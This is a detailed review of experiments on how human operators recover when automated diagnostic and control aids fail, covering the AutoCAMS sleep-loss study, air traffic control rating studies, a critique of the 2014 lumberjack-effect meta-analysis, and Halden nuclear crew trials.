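Participants who noticed the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they saw that something didn't fit and looked more closely. Those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The two groups had spent similar time per reading in the earlier blocks, so a supervisor could not have used that measure from their click records to predict who would miss the mistake.

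Manzey and colleagues interpreted this as "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that participants kept opening the readings as instructed but no longer paid attention to what they showed. The researchers thought it unlikely that participants had misunderstood the readings, given their training. Some participants may have seen the conflict and quickly decided that the aid must be right, which is harder to rule out because such a decision need not take extra time. The researchers accepted that the data were not conclusive, and in their second experiment they asked participants what they had seen.

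In block 5, which came next, the aided participants diagnosed faults alone and were about as accurate as in block 1. Most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis therefore probably still had the skill to find the real fault, but didn't use it when the aid had already given them an answer.

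## How sleep loss, workload, fatigue and trust affect recovery

The students in the daytime AutoCAMS experiment were probably well rested when they lost their aids. But control rooms also run at night, and an operator may have been awake for most of a day when the diagnostic software fails. Tiredness could make the unaided work harder. It could also change how people use the aid before it fails, and so how prepared they are to work without it.

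Sleep loss seems to make it harder to recover from losing a highly automated aid, although the statistical evidence is borderline. People's own ratings of their workload, fatigue and trust have predicted recovery less consistently.

### AutoCAMS by day and after 20 hours awake

In an experiment published in 2011, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin trained 32 engineering students to manage faults in AutoCAMS. They randomly assigned half the students to information analysis support (diagnosis only) and the other half to action implementation support (diagnosis and recovery).

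Every student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half of each group had the night session first. The students had to get up at 8 a.m. on the day of a session, and a motion sensor recorded whether they did. They had therefore been awake for 20 hours when the night session began and for 24 when it ended. The night session also fell at the low point of the body's daily rhythm, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sleep loss from the effect of the time of day, though night workers usually face both.

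Each session had the same five 40-minute blocks as the daytime experiment with three aids. The first and last blocks were manual. The misdiagnosed fault at the end of block 4 occurred only in the second session.

The researchers could compare the same person by day and by night, and compare the two aids. By block 5 of the night session, both groups had been awake equally long, so growing sleepiness alone cannot explain a difference between them. But because no group worked manually throughout, the researchers could not tell whether either aid leaves a tired person worse off than someone who has worked unaided all night.

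The students were clearly sleepier at night. On a scale from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep), they averaged 4.67 at night and 2.44 by day, and the night ratings rose during the session. Their reaction times differed less. In a simple reaction-time test before the first block, they took 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day.

### Performance at night before and after losing the aid

Accuracy was high in all conditions. The first repair order was correct for 92% and 96% of faults in the two manual blocks and for more than 98% with an aid. Neither the time of day nor the type of aid had a clear effect on accuracy. The conditions differed in speed and in control of the oxygen supply.

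With their aid available, users of action implementation support identified faults as quickly at night as by day. Users of information analysis support were slower at night in their first aided block, then caught up. The researchers concluded that an aid protects tired operators' performance better when it takes over manual work as well as diagnosis than when it only provides a diagnosis.

The advantage reversed in block 5, when the researchers withdrew the aids. Action implementation support, the more automated aid, had protected performance at night until then, but its users now took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day. Users of information analysis support had no more difficulty returning to manual work at night than by day. Out-of-target error followed much the same pattern.

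The evidence for this pattern is borderline. The relevant test is a three-way interaction, which shows whether the day-night difference changed differently over the five blocks for the two aids. The result was F(4, 120) = 2.41, p = .05 for fault identification time and F(4, 120) = 2.13, p < .09 for out-of-target error. The second result misses the usual threshold. The researchers discussed effects with p-values up to .10 because a real decline in tired operators could matter in practice. That policy is sensible for spotting possible dangers, but it also lets through more chance results.

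The tests also covered all five blocks at once, so the information analysis group's slow start in block 2 and the other group's poor finish in block 5 both contributed to the same statistic. The researchers attributed the interaction to these two blocks by comparing the groups' curves. Comparing the two aids directly in block 5 would have tested recovery better, but with 16 people in each group, the result might well have been inconclusive.

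The daytime experiment with three aids offers some support, because people in it also controlled the oxygen supply worse after using action implementation support. But diagnosis in that experiment became faster after people lost their aids. The slower diagnosis at night is therefore a new problem, and lack of practice with the oxygen controls does not obviously explain it.

### Careful checking of wrong advice

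Tired operators did better, however, on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed. Only one of the 16 students who met it at night followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with seven of the 16 who met it by day. The type of aid made no difference.

Each student encountered this fault once, so the comparison is between different people, and the counts are small. The researchers' analysis gave p < .02, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about .04. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain.

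The records of what students looked at make the result more convincing because they cover the same 32 people by day and by night. With the aid working, students took an average of 22.7 seconds to send their first repair order at night, compared with 19.6 seconds by day. They opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis at night, compared with 92% by day.

Skipping checks was also associated with errors. Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, those who followed it had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings across the aided blocks, compared with 94.9% for those who rejected it. For the misdiagnosed fault itself, the figures were 61.5% and 100%. In the experiment with three aids, however, most people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, so more checking would have helped them less.

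The researchers had thought it quite possible that tired operators would check the aid less. Earlier work on sleep loss in process control had found that tired operators gather information in less demanding ways, and accepting an aid's diagnosis unchecked takes very little effort. The researchers offered two explanations for the extra care. Tired people may know that they are impaired and avoid taking risks, or they may keep busy to stay awake. If the second explanation is right, the extra checking might disappear on a busy night, when operators already have plenty to do.

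In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 military personnel, whose jobs involve similar work, search sonar images of the seabed for threatening objects while staying awake for about 24 hours. An aid circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Participants accepted 26.8% of the wrong cues they saw when alert, 21.2% in a session that began at 12:30 a.m., and 23.1% at 7 a.m. The Bayes factor was 1.01, so the data fit a real change and no change about equally well.

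These professionals did not become more gullible when tired, but they did not clearly become more careful either. Their trust in the aid fell, but they had also seen more of its mistakes by then, so the cause is unclear. Practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue because the sessions always ran in the same order. Participants also became worse at judging their own accuracy, and by the final session they were more confident about incorrect detections. If that happens in a control room, a tired operator might feel sure of a mistaken diagnosis and stop looking for the real fault. Smith and colleagues tested unaided search only while people were alert, so their experiment does not measure recovery.

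### Why tired operators could check well and recover badly

The Berlin researchers interpreted their results using psychologist Robert Hockey's 1997 compensatory control model. According to this model, people under stress or fatigue protect their most important task by putting in more effort and letting less important tasks slip.

The results from the secondary tasks fit this account fairly well. By day, students responded to the "communication link" icon faster with an aid (1,907 milliseconds) than without one (2,006 milliseconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even in the aided blocks, and they rated their effort higher. But they recorded carbon dioxide levels about as punctually at night as by day.

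Tired operators can keep checking diagnoses carefully by giving less attention to the communication icon. The aid has already identified a fault, such as a leaking oxygen valve, so the operator only has to open the few readings that would confirm or contradict it, which takes a few extra seconds.

Losing the aid is much more demanding. Users of information analysis support had to start finding faults themselves, but they were already choosing the actions and controlling the oxygen. Users of action implementation support had to take on all three jobs at once, at the end of a night in which they were already working hard to keep up. They may have had no effort left to add. Rated effort rose sharply at night after block 4, but overall workload ratings did not differ reliably between the two aids, as one might expect them to if this explanation were right.

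The result also suggests that checking an aid's diagnoses has limited value as practice. Both groups verified the diagnoses about equally thoroughly, so they should have maintained their diagnostic skills about equally well. Yet at night, users of action implementation support apparently found faults less readily than the others in block 5. Practice in diagnosis may help less when a tired person has to control the system by hand while diagnosing faults.

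A plant manager who tested night crews only by having the aid give wrong advice could feel reassured, because the crews would catch most of the errors. The manager would have to switch the aid off to find out whether the crews can cope without it.

### Two aids in air traffic control

Operators' tiredness is harder to gauge at work than in a sleep-deprivation experiment, and their state changes from hour to hour. Griffiths and colleagues tried to predict from people's own ratings when they would be in a poor state to take over.

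Their air traffic control experiment had 204 students, 102 with each of two aids. The less automated aid highlighted every pair of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones were in conflict and then tell an aircraft to climb. The more automated aid picked out the real conflicts and resolved them itself. Both aids failed on the same six conflicts, which the less automated aid did not highlight and the more automated aid did not resolve.

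Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. The proportion resolved did not differ significantly between the aids (p = .14). The delay fits the lumberjack effect, but it has more than one possible cause. Students with the highlighting aid were still judging and resolving conflicts throughout, which kept them in practice and gave them a reason to watch the map. They also intervened more often in pairs that would have passed safely, so some of their speed may have come from a greater readiness to act. In real air traffic control, that readiness would mean more unnecessary altitude changes.

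The simulation paused every three minutes so that students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the last two ratings of each measure before each failure and tested whether these averages predicted what the student did next. The second rating came about three minutes before the failure, on average.

### Comparing people with others and with themselves

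A high fatigue rating can mean that a person is generally more tired than other people (a between-person difference) or more tired than usual (a within-person difference).

Suppose the average workload rating in the whole sample is 5, and one student averages 6 over the session, so her between-person value is 6 − 5 = +1. Just before a missed conflict she gives ratings of 8 and 7, which average 7.5, so her within-person value for that conflict is 7.5 − 6 = +1.5. The between-person value might help an employer decide whom to put on a shift. A system that adjusts itself during the shift needs the within-person value, because it has to respond to changes in the same operator's workload.

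In the experiment, differences within the same person accounted for 63% of the variation in whether people resolved a missed conflict and 85% of the variation in how quickly they did so. Changes in a person's state, such as fatigue, could explain some of this within-person variation, but not necessarily most of it, since some conflicts were probably harder to spot than others and luck also plays a part.

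With both groups combined, the ratings predicted whether students resolved a missed conflict but not how fast. Griffiths and colleagues report how many times more or less likely students were to resolve a conflict for each additional point on the scale, but these figures come from logistic regression and are best read as changes in the odds. For example, a one-point rise in workload was associated with dividing the odds by 1.75. If a student would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts, the odds would drop from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, or about 70%.

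| One point higher in | Both aids combined | Highlighting aid | Resolving aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, relative to own average | odds ÷ 1.75 | odds ÷ 2.02 | odds ÷ 1.51 |
| Workload, relative to other people | no reliable effect | odds ÷ 1.21 | no reliable effect |
| Fatigue, relative to own average | odds ÷ 1.40 | odds ÷ 1.71 | no reliable effect |
| Fatigue, relative to other people | odds ÷ 1.13 | odds ÷ 1.17 | no reliable effect |
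| Trust, relative to own average | odds × 1.36 | odds × 1.54 | no reliable effect |

A model that allowed the effects of fatigue and trust to differ between the aids fitted no better than one that treated them as the same, so the data don't support concluding from the last two columns that these factors matter only with the highlighting aid. An effect can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in the other even when the true effect is the same in both.

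The ratings also predicted speed within the separate groups in two cases. With the highlighting aid, students responded 5.76 seconds more slowly for each point their workload exceeded their own average. With the resolving aid, students who were generally more engaged than others responded 3.39 seconds faster per point of engagement.

The workload result is the most convincing, since it appeared with both aids. But high workload may not have caused the missed conflict, because busy traffic could both raise workload and make a conflict harder to see. Workload and fatigue ratings were also somewhat correlated, and the researchers analyzed each rating separately, so the results cannot show which of the two impaired recovery. The combined analysis included 24 tests, covering three effects for each pairing of four ratings with two measures of recovery. Four tests were significant, where chance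 alone would produce about one. At least one of the four probably reflects a real effect, but any single result could be due to chance.

Stable differences between people may also reflect skill rather than fatigue. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, found that people who were better at detecting conflicts manually intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. Someone with little skill might both find the task more tiring and miss more conflicts, and rest would then do little to improve their performance. However, even a direct measure of skill left much of the variation in how people responded to failures unexplained.

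In air traffic control, Griffiths and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of fatigue depended on the aid, whereas in the AutoCAMS experiment sleep loss seemed to do more harm after the more automated aid failed. The air traffic control students were tired from an afternoon's work at most, and each failure added a single conflict to an otherwise normal task. The AutoCAMS students had missed a night's sleep and lost their aid for 40 minutes. A highly automated aid may be especially risky only when operators are severely fatigued and must take over the whole task at once, but the AutoCAMS evidence is too weak to settle this.

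### Findings that did not replicate

An earlier experiment by the same team, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024, first online in 2022), also tried to predict recovery. It tested only the resolving aid, with 102 participants. The 2025 experiment repeated that condition with the same number of people but did not replicate the earlier study's main findings.

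| Rise relative to own average | Earlier experiment | 2025 experiment, same aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | slower recovery among people with average or high trust | no reliable effect |
| Fatigue | faster recovery among people with low fatigue | no reliable effect |
| Workload | no effect | fewer missed conflicts resolved |

The original effects were sizable. Among people with high trust, each additional point of trust was associated with a delay of 9.79 seconds. Among people with low fatigue, each additional point of fatigue was associated with a response 5.24 seconds faster.

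Unlike the earlier participants, the 2025 participants first spent an hour judging whether pairs of aircraft would conflict. Griffiths and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because recovery was about equally fast and accurate in the two experiments. But the 2025 participants reported more fatigue. The earlier benefit had appeared only in people who were less tired than the rest, perhaps because a little extra effort woke them up. In a more tired sample, even the least tired people may have been too tired for this to help. The 2025 participants also reported a higher workload, which could have made its harmful effect easier to detect.

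The earlier findings may instead have been due to chance. They were interactions, in which the effect of a change in someone's state depended on that person's average, and such effects are hard to estimate with six failures per person. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same aid, the same simulation and similar students. If the predictions don't carry over between experiments that similar, there is little reason to expect them to hold for working controllers, although a failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is zero.

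The findings on trust are particularly confusing. In the earlier experiment, rising trust was associated with slower recovery, as one would expect if people had stopped watching. In the 2025 experiment, it was associated with resolving more of the missed conflicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that trust had risen because students were learning to predict what the automation would and would not do, which would help them notice its failures. Another possibility is that trust and skill both simply grew during the session. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), another air traffic control experiment, found that trust increased with time on task until the automation failed. The main models in the 2025 analysis had no term for time, so they could not separate the effects of learning and trust.

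### Adjusting automation to the operator's state

The researchers wanted to predict recovery for use in adaptive systems, which respond to the operator's state by changing how much the automation does or how they schedule and display the work. For instance, if a controller's workload rises, the system could take over more of the conflicts.

Even the workload result, the strongest of the predictors, does not show that having the aid take over more conflicts would help. That would mean moving from the highlighting aid to the resolving aid, and recovery with the resolving aid was 12.1 seconds slower. With the highlighting aid, each extra point of workload was associated with a 5.76-second delay. If workload caused that delay, the switch would have to lower workload by about two points to offset the slower recovery. Average workload did not differ significantly between the two aids, so the switch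 might not lower it that much. The AutoCAMS night session raises a similar doubt, because the aid that best supported tired people while it worked seemed to leave them worse off afterwards.

Moving some of the work to a quieter period or to a colleague would avoid this trade-off, because it could lower the operator's workload without taking away practice at the task. The two air traffic control experiments tested only whether ratings could predict recovery, not the effect of this or any other automatic adjustment.

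A designer would also need a practical way to measure the operator's state. Controllers can't stop every three minutes to fill in ratings. Eye tracking and heart-rate measures would not interrupt them, but researchers still disagree about how well they reflect workload or fatigue. Trust poses a more basic problem, because the results of the two experiments conflict on whether a rise in trust is cause for concern.

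Telling operators about the state of the automation may be easier than having the system estimate how tired they are. Bowden and colleagues told participants how reliable the automation would be, and in some conditions said that its reliability would vary. The automation then missed a single conflict, and participants detected this failure better when it came at a time they expected reliability to be low. Many real aids have known weak spots, such as a sensor that is due for replacement or a type of fault the software handles badly. An operator who knows about them can watch more closely at the right time.

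## Degree of automation across 18 experiments

The experiments described so far had mixed results on whether a more automated aid leaves people worse off when it fails. In the daytime AutoCAMS experiment, users of the most automated aid controlled the oxygen worst after the failure, but Lorenz and colleagues had found the slowest recovery with a moderately automated aid. In 2014, a team from Germany and the United States published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 18 experiments to look for a general pattern.

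The team concluded that the lumberjack effect is real. There is strong evidence that more automation improves routine performance, but the evidence that it worsens return-to-manual performance is fragile and comes from only nine of the studies.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, one of the team, explained the name in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021) with the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". Wickens attributed the drop in performance to slow detection, poor situation awareness and lost skill, all of which should get worse as the automation takes over more of the work.

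A designer has to weigh the harm from a failure, multiplied by its probability, against the everyday benefit. Suppose an aid saves 10 seconds on each fault when it works but fails once in 100 faults, and recovery then takes 300 seconds longer than it would have taken someone who always worked by hand. Over 100 faults, the aid saves 990 seconds and loses 300. It is worth using if a five-minute delay is only inconvenient, but not if the delay could be fatal.

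It also matters at what degree of automation performance after a failure starts to decline. If performance stays level up to a fairly high degree of automation and only then drops, designers can automate up to that point without making it worse, but if it declines steadily, each increase in automation does some harm.

### Choosing and ranking the studies

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Three of the four researchers later described a stricter rule in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), which said that a study also had to measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. The published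 table does not quite fit that description, because it gives only a value for routine performance for two of the studies.

Within each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0 and the least automated aid at 1. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the original study had found a significant difference between them (p < .05). When a study had several measures of the same thing, such as speed and accuracy, the researchers combined the rankings into one.

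Most meta-analyses pool effect sizes, which measure how large each difference was. The researchers could not do this because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, and excluding the papers that didn't would have removed much of the pool. They could have estimated effect sizes from the published F ratios, but they wanted to rank the conditions, and an F ratio for three or more conditions does not show their order.

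### Kendall's tau for three aids

The researchers compared the two rankings in each study using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. In the daytime experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, the return-to-manual ranks are based on out-of-target error, on which users of action implementation support did worst and the other two groups did not differ.

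| Aid | Degree of automation (rank) | Return-to-manual performance (rank, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Information analysis support | 1 | 2.5 |
| Action selection support | 2 | 2.5 |
| Action implementation support | 3 | 1 |

Three aids make three pairs. Information analysis and action selection support tie on performance, so their pair counts 0. In each of the other two pairs, performance is worse with the more automated aid, so each counts −1, for a total of −2.

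Tau is −2 divided by the square root of the number of pairs that differ in automation times the number that differ in performance. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in performance, so the divisor is √(3 × 2) = √6, or about 2.45. Tau is therefore −2/√6 = −.816, the value in the published table.

The tau of −.816 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the result behind it was weak and appeared in only one of three measures. If the researchers averaged the ranks across the measures, the many ties in the other two would still have left action implementation support in last place, and tau would have been the same as if all three measures had shown a large drop in performance.

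The method is even cruder when a study compares only two aids. There is only one pair, so tau is either −1 or +1 if the difference is significant. If it is not, the pair counts as a tie, and the researchers recorded 0. Some hypothetical studies illustrate the effect.

| Study of two aids (invented) | Delay with the more automated aid | p | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 participants | 2 seconds | .03 | −1 |
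| 20 participants | 40 seconds | .08 | 0 |

The small delay counts as the strongest possible support for the lumberjack effect, while the large one counts as no support. The averages across studies also give each study the same weight, whatever its size. Tau has no units, so a designer can't use it in calculations such as weighing 990 seconds saved against 300 lost.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) expressed "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the effects of automation. The meta-analysts acknowledged that sorting results into significant and nonsignificant was coarse, and thought it might have led them to underestimate the trends. This is quite possible, because many of the studies were small, and small studies often miss real effects, which this method records as zeros.

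### The averages for routine and return-to-manual performance

Routine performance improved with the degree of automation. The average tau was +.51 across 16 studies (p < .001). Twelve values were positive, three were zero and one was negative.

Some of this benefit comes from comparing an aid with no aid. For example, the experiment by Manzey and colleagues has a routine value of +.913 (5/√30) because the manual group is worst of the four conditions, two aids tie and the most automated aid is best. The return-to-manual value for the same experiment covers only the three aids. The two averages therefore do not compare quite the same conditions, and the routine average would probably be lower without the manual groups.

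The average for return-to-manual performance was −.34 across nine studies (p = .03). The researchers counted only complete breakdowns here, in which people had to resume the task by hand after a period of reliable support. The nine included the two AutoCAMS experiments by the Berlin group, two reports by Lorenz and colleagues, an experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), and one by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) with air traffic controllers.

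| Study | Tau for return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|
| AutoCAMS, by day and after sleep loss | −1 |
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | −.837 |
| AutoCAMS, three aids by day | −.816 |
| Kaber and colleagues (2000) | −.408 |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2002), one report | −.333 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | 0 |
| One further study | 0 |
| Endsley and Kaber (1999) | +.025 |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2002), other report | +.333 |

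Five values are negative, and only one is clearly positive. In every study that measured both kinds of performance, except Metzger and Parasuraman's, automation was more favourably related to routine performance than to return-to-manual performance. This pattern is what the lumberjack effect predicts, and it is more robust than the average alone.

The average is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Their clear prediction makes that choice defensible, but an ordinary two-tailed test on the same nine values gives p of about .06.

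The sleep-loss experiment's score of −1 is also doubtful. The experiment had two aids, so it could only score −1, 0 or +1. The meta-analysis required p below .05, and the evidence for a difference in recovery was borderline. The stronger of the two results was F(4, 120) = 2.41, just short of the required value of about 2.45. Under a strict reading of the rule, the two aids tie and the study scores 0. The average for all nine studies then shrinks to −.23, with a one-tailed p of about .065.

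So whether the pooled effect is significant depends on one borderline result. The effect may still be real, since −.23 is in the predicted direction and the coding may have masked performance losses in other studies. But the researchers wrote that their results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the lumberjack hypothesis, which is too strong a claim for return-to-manual performance.

The nine studies are also less varied than they may appear, because eight of them belong to two lines of research, one using simulated spacecraft systems and the other led by Endsley and Kaber. An unusual feature of AutoCAMS, such as how hard it is to control the oxygen by hand, could affect several of the values at once.

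### Situation awareness as the explanation

The researchers suspected that people recover badly because they have lost situation awareness. Across 11 studies, awareness declined as automation increased, with a barely significant average tau of −.29 (p = .049). Wickens later called the effect weak and pointed out that a correlation does not show that lost awareness causes poor recovery.

The way the researchers measured awareness adds to the doubt. They counted both direct tests, such as stopping a simulation and asking about its current state, and indirect signs, such as commission errors. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues has an awareness value of −.707. Tau would have this value (−3/√18) if the manual group did best and the three aided groups tied. The commission errors fit that pattern, since they were rare without an aid and about equally common with all three. If the value came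 from those errors, it shows that people with an aid were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than people without one were to make the same mistake, but not that awareness fell further as the aid did more.

More recent work supports part of this explanation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive relationship between situation awareness and task performance. This finding does not show how much awareness people lose as automation increases, or whether that loss explains their difficulty after the automation fails.

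### The claimed boundary between analysis and action

The meta-analysis's most influential claim for designers is that people become much more vulnerable to failures once an aid selects actions for them. The researchers based this on six studies that compared aids that only help people work out what is happening with aids that also choose what to do about it. In these studies, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full pool.

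The −.90 does not come from six studies. Only two of them have a return-to-manual value at all, and both are AutoCAMS experiments from the Berlin laboratory, with values of −.816 and −1. Their average is −.908. The other four have no value in that column. Jamieson and Skraaning reprinted the rows for two of these four, a study of military personnel supervising several unmanned aircraft and one of airline pilots, and the return-to-manual cells are blank. The averages for the whole table confirm the remaining two gaps, because they come out right only if those studies' values belong to other columns. (The routine figure is slightly off too, since the six values in the table average +.74.)

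The daytime AutoCAMS experiment found the drop one step after the boundary between analysis and action selection. The other AutoCAMS experiment could not have located the drop at that boundary, because it did not test all three aids.

| Step up in automation | Daytime experiment | Sleep-loss experiment |
|---|---|---|
| From information analysis to action selection | No drop in manual control | Not tested |
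| From action selection to action implementation | Drop in manual control | Not tested |
| From information analysis straight to action implementation | Drop in manual control | Worse recovery at night (borderline) |

In the sleep-loss experiment, the more automated aid both chose the actions and carried them out, so either function could have caused the trouble. A boundary between choosing actions and carrying them out fits the two experiments better than the boundary the researchers proposed.

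The researchers explained their boundary with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. An operator who chooses each action should therefore keep a better understanding of the system than one who follows a list. The hypothesis is reasonable, although following a list did no measurable harm in the daytime AutoCAMS experiment.

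Studies in which the automation gave wrong guidance provide better support for the boundary. Manzey and colleagues cite two experiments, one with pilots and one on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a specific action. Wickens described another, in which people steered a simulated robotic arm. Some steered without automation, some followed a line that showed the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. On the seventh trial the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. People who followed the line themselves did almost as well as those without automation, but those with the autopilot did much worse.

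These results suggest that people resist bad guidance better when they still have to decide or act for themselves. But noticing bad guidance is a different task from working without an aid, so performance may well start to suffer at a different degree of automation for each. The autopilot in the robotic arm experiment also both chose and carried out the actions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of automating each.

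### Whether any degree of automation is free of cost

The researchers rejected the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They argued that routine and return-to-manual performance trade off directly, so each increase in automation adds some risk. Where return to manual work is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions as well as carrying them out, which they thought would keep the risk fairly low.

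A correlation of −.34 can't establish that every increase in automation worsens return-to-manual performance. It would be negative whether performance fell a little with each increase or stayed level for several and then dropped sharply. The researchers acknowledged that ranks could not show whether the relationship was linear. The daytime AutoCAMS experiment, though small, found no decline in return-to-manual performance when recommended actions were added to a diagnosis. The pooled results therefore give designers more reason to let operators carry out actions than to let them choose the actions.

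The researchers also checked whether the strength of the trade-off differed between students and professionals, between single and multiple tasks, and between kinds of display. They found no visible differences, but with only nine return-to-manual values they had little chance of finding any. Only one of those values came from professionals, the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study, and it was zero.

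The researchers were reluctant to dismiss better displays, and Wickens has since argued that they could reduce the drop in performance when an aid fails without making the aid less automated. He reported results from 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and they coped with this first failure much better than the rest. All of them used a highly automated aid, however, so the results do not show whether the display removes the difference between more and less automated aids. Wickens acknowledged that nobody had yet run an experiment that varied both the display and the degree of automation.

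### Later pooled analyses

Later meta-analyses have addressed related questions but have not repeated the comparison of return-to-manual performance across degrees of automation. *Teaming With Technology* pooled studies comparing adaptive automation, in which the amount of help changes during the task, with fixed automation or manual work. Its outcomes include recovery from failures and retention of skills, but a benefit from varying the amount of help would not show how much fixed help is safe. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of what drivers do while a car partly drives itself, including where they look and whether they take up other activities. Their analysis may help explain why drivers are slow to notice a failure, but it does not measure how well they drive afterwards.

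The 2014 averages are therefore still the main pooled estimate, and a new analysis could improve on them considerably. The air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had 204 participants, far more than either AutoCAMS experiment, and reported a delay in seconds that a meta-analysis could use as an effect size. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) also adds evidence on the boundary between choosing and carrying out actions. It examined action recommendation and action implementation in a simulated submarine task and measured return-to-manual performance. Pooling the effect sizes from such studies, weighted by study size, would show how much performance people lose at each step.

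## Tests with professional operators

The 2014 meta-analysis included almost no return-to-manual results from professionals. Unlike students who learned AutoCAMS the day before, nuclear operators and airline pilots have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can catch their mistakes, so they might recover well regardless of what their aid had been doing. But they have also had far longer to get used to relying on it.

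Two simulator studies tested professionals on serious failures. Nuclear control room crews performed about equally well at every degree of automation, and researchers still disagree about whether the experiment tested the lumberjack effect. Among Airbus A330 crews that had lost the automatic fuel system, the best would have landed with more than four tonnes of fuel and the worst would have run out.

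### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

The nuclear experiment took place in 2002 in a simulator of a whole control room at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed it along with three other studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), and published a journal article on the experiment in 2019.

Eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerized procedure system, which shows the plant's written procedures on a screen and, in its more automated forms, carries out steps itself. Each crew worked in a manual condition and with three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning ranked these degrees using the four-stage framework of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and an engineering standard for procedure systems.

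Each session began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, the small valves that control the larger relief valves, and checked that every relief valve had closed again. One pilot valve failed, so its relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a block valve on the same line.

A larger disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, and the plant needed the relief system to stay safe. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly, the reactor would lose coolant and its temperature would fall fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again. The researchers randomly assigned four versions of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the four conditions.

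Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. Situation awareness appeared to improve with more automation. The researchers measured it by asking operators after each scenario how important eight process variables had been, and scoring how often the answers agreed with those of experts. But with more automation, the operators reported worse cooperation with the system, F(3, 63) = 14.69, and more out-of-the-loop problems, F(3, 63) = 5.12.

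The awareness result is weaker than it looks. The overall test gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, just short of the 2.75 needed for p < .05, which corresponds to about 11% of the relevant variation in scores. Jamieson and Skraaning report an effect size of .30, or 30%, but that figure probably belongs to a separate test for a steady upward trend, which gave p = .01. Testing for a trend is reasonable when the conditions have a natural order. However, the error degrees of freedom (63) imply that the analysis treated 22 operators as separate cases, although they worked in only eight crews. Crewmates lived through the same events, so their answers were not independent and the p-values overstate the evidence. The same caution applies to the operators' opinions, though the result for cooperation is strong enough to hold up under a fairly large correction.

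### Failure of the plant and failure of the aid

From these results Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that "the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". In a 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. They argued that to test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have made the procedure system disappear, suggest wrong steps or fail to report a critical state of the relief system.

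The relief-valve test shows how different these events are for a crew.

| Event (only the top row happened at Halden) | Procedure system | The crew's task |
|---|---|---|
| The plant fails | Works, but cannot complete the next step | Find out why and close the block valve |
| The aid disappears | Gone | Continue the test by hand from the right step |
| The aid is wrong | Shows the stuck valve as closed | Notice the false reading, then close the block valve |
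| Plant and aid both fail | Gone | Notice the stuck valve, diagnose it and close the block valve unaided |

In the top row, the stuck valve prevented the conditions for the next step from being met, so the automation could not proceed. Stopping partway through a test also draws attention to where something has gone wrong. More automation could well help a crew in that situation, as Wickens and colleagues pointed out, but still leave the crew worse off when the system is unavailable.

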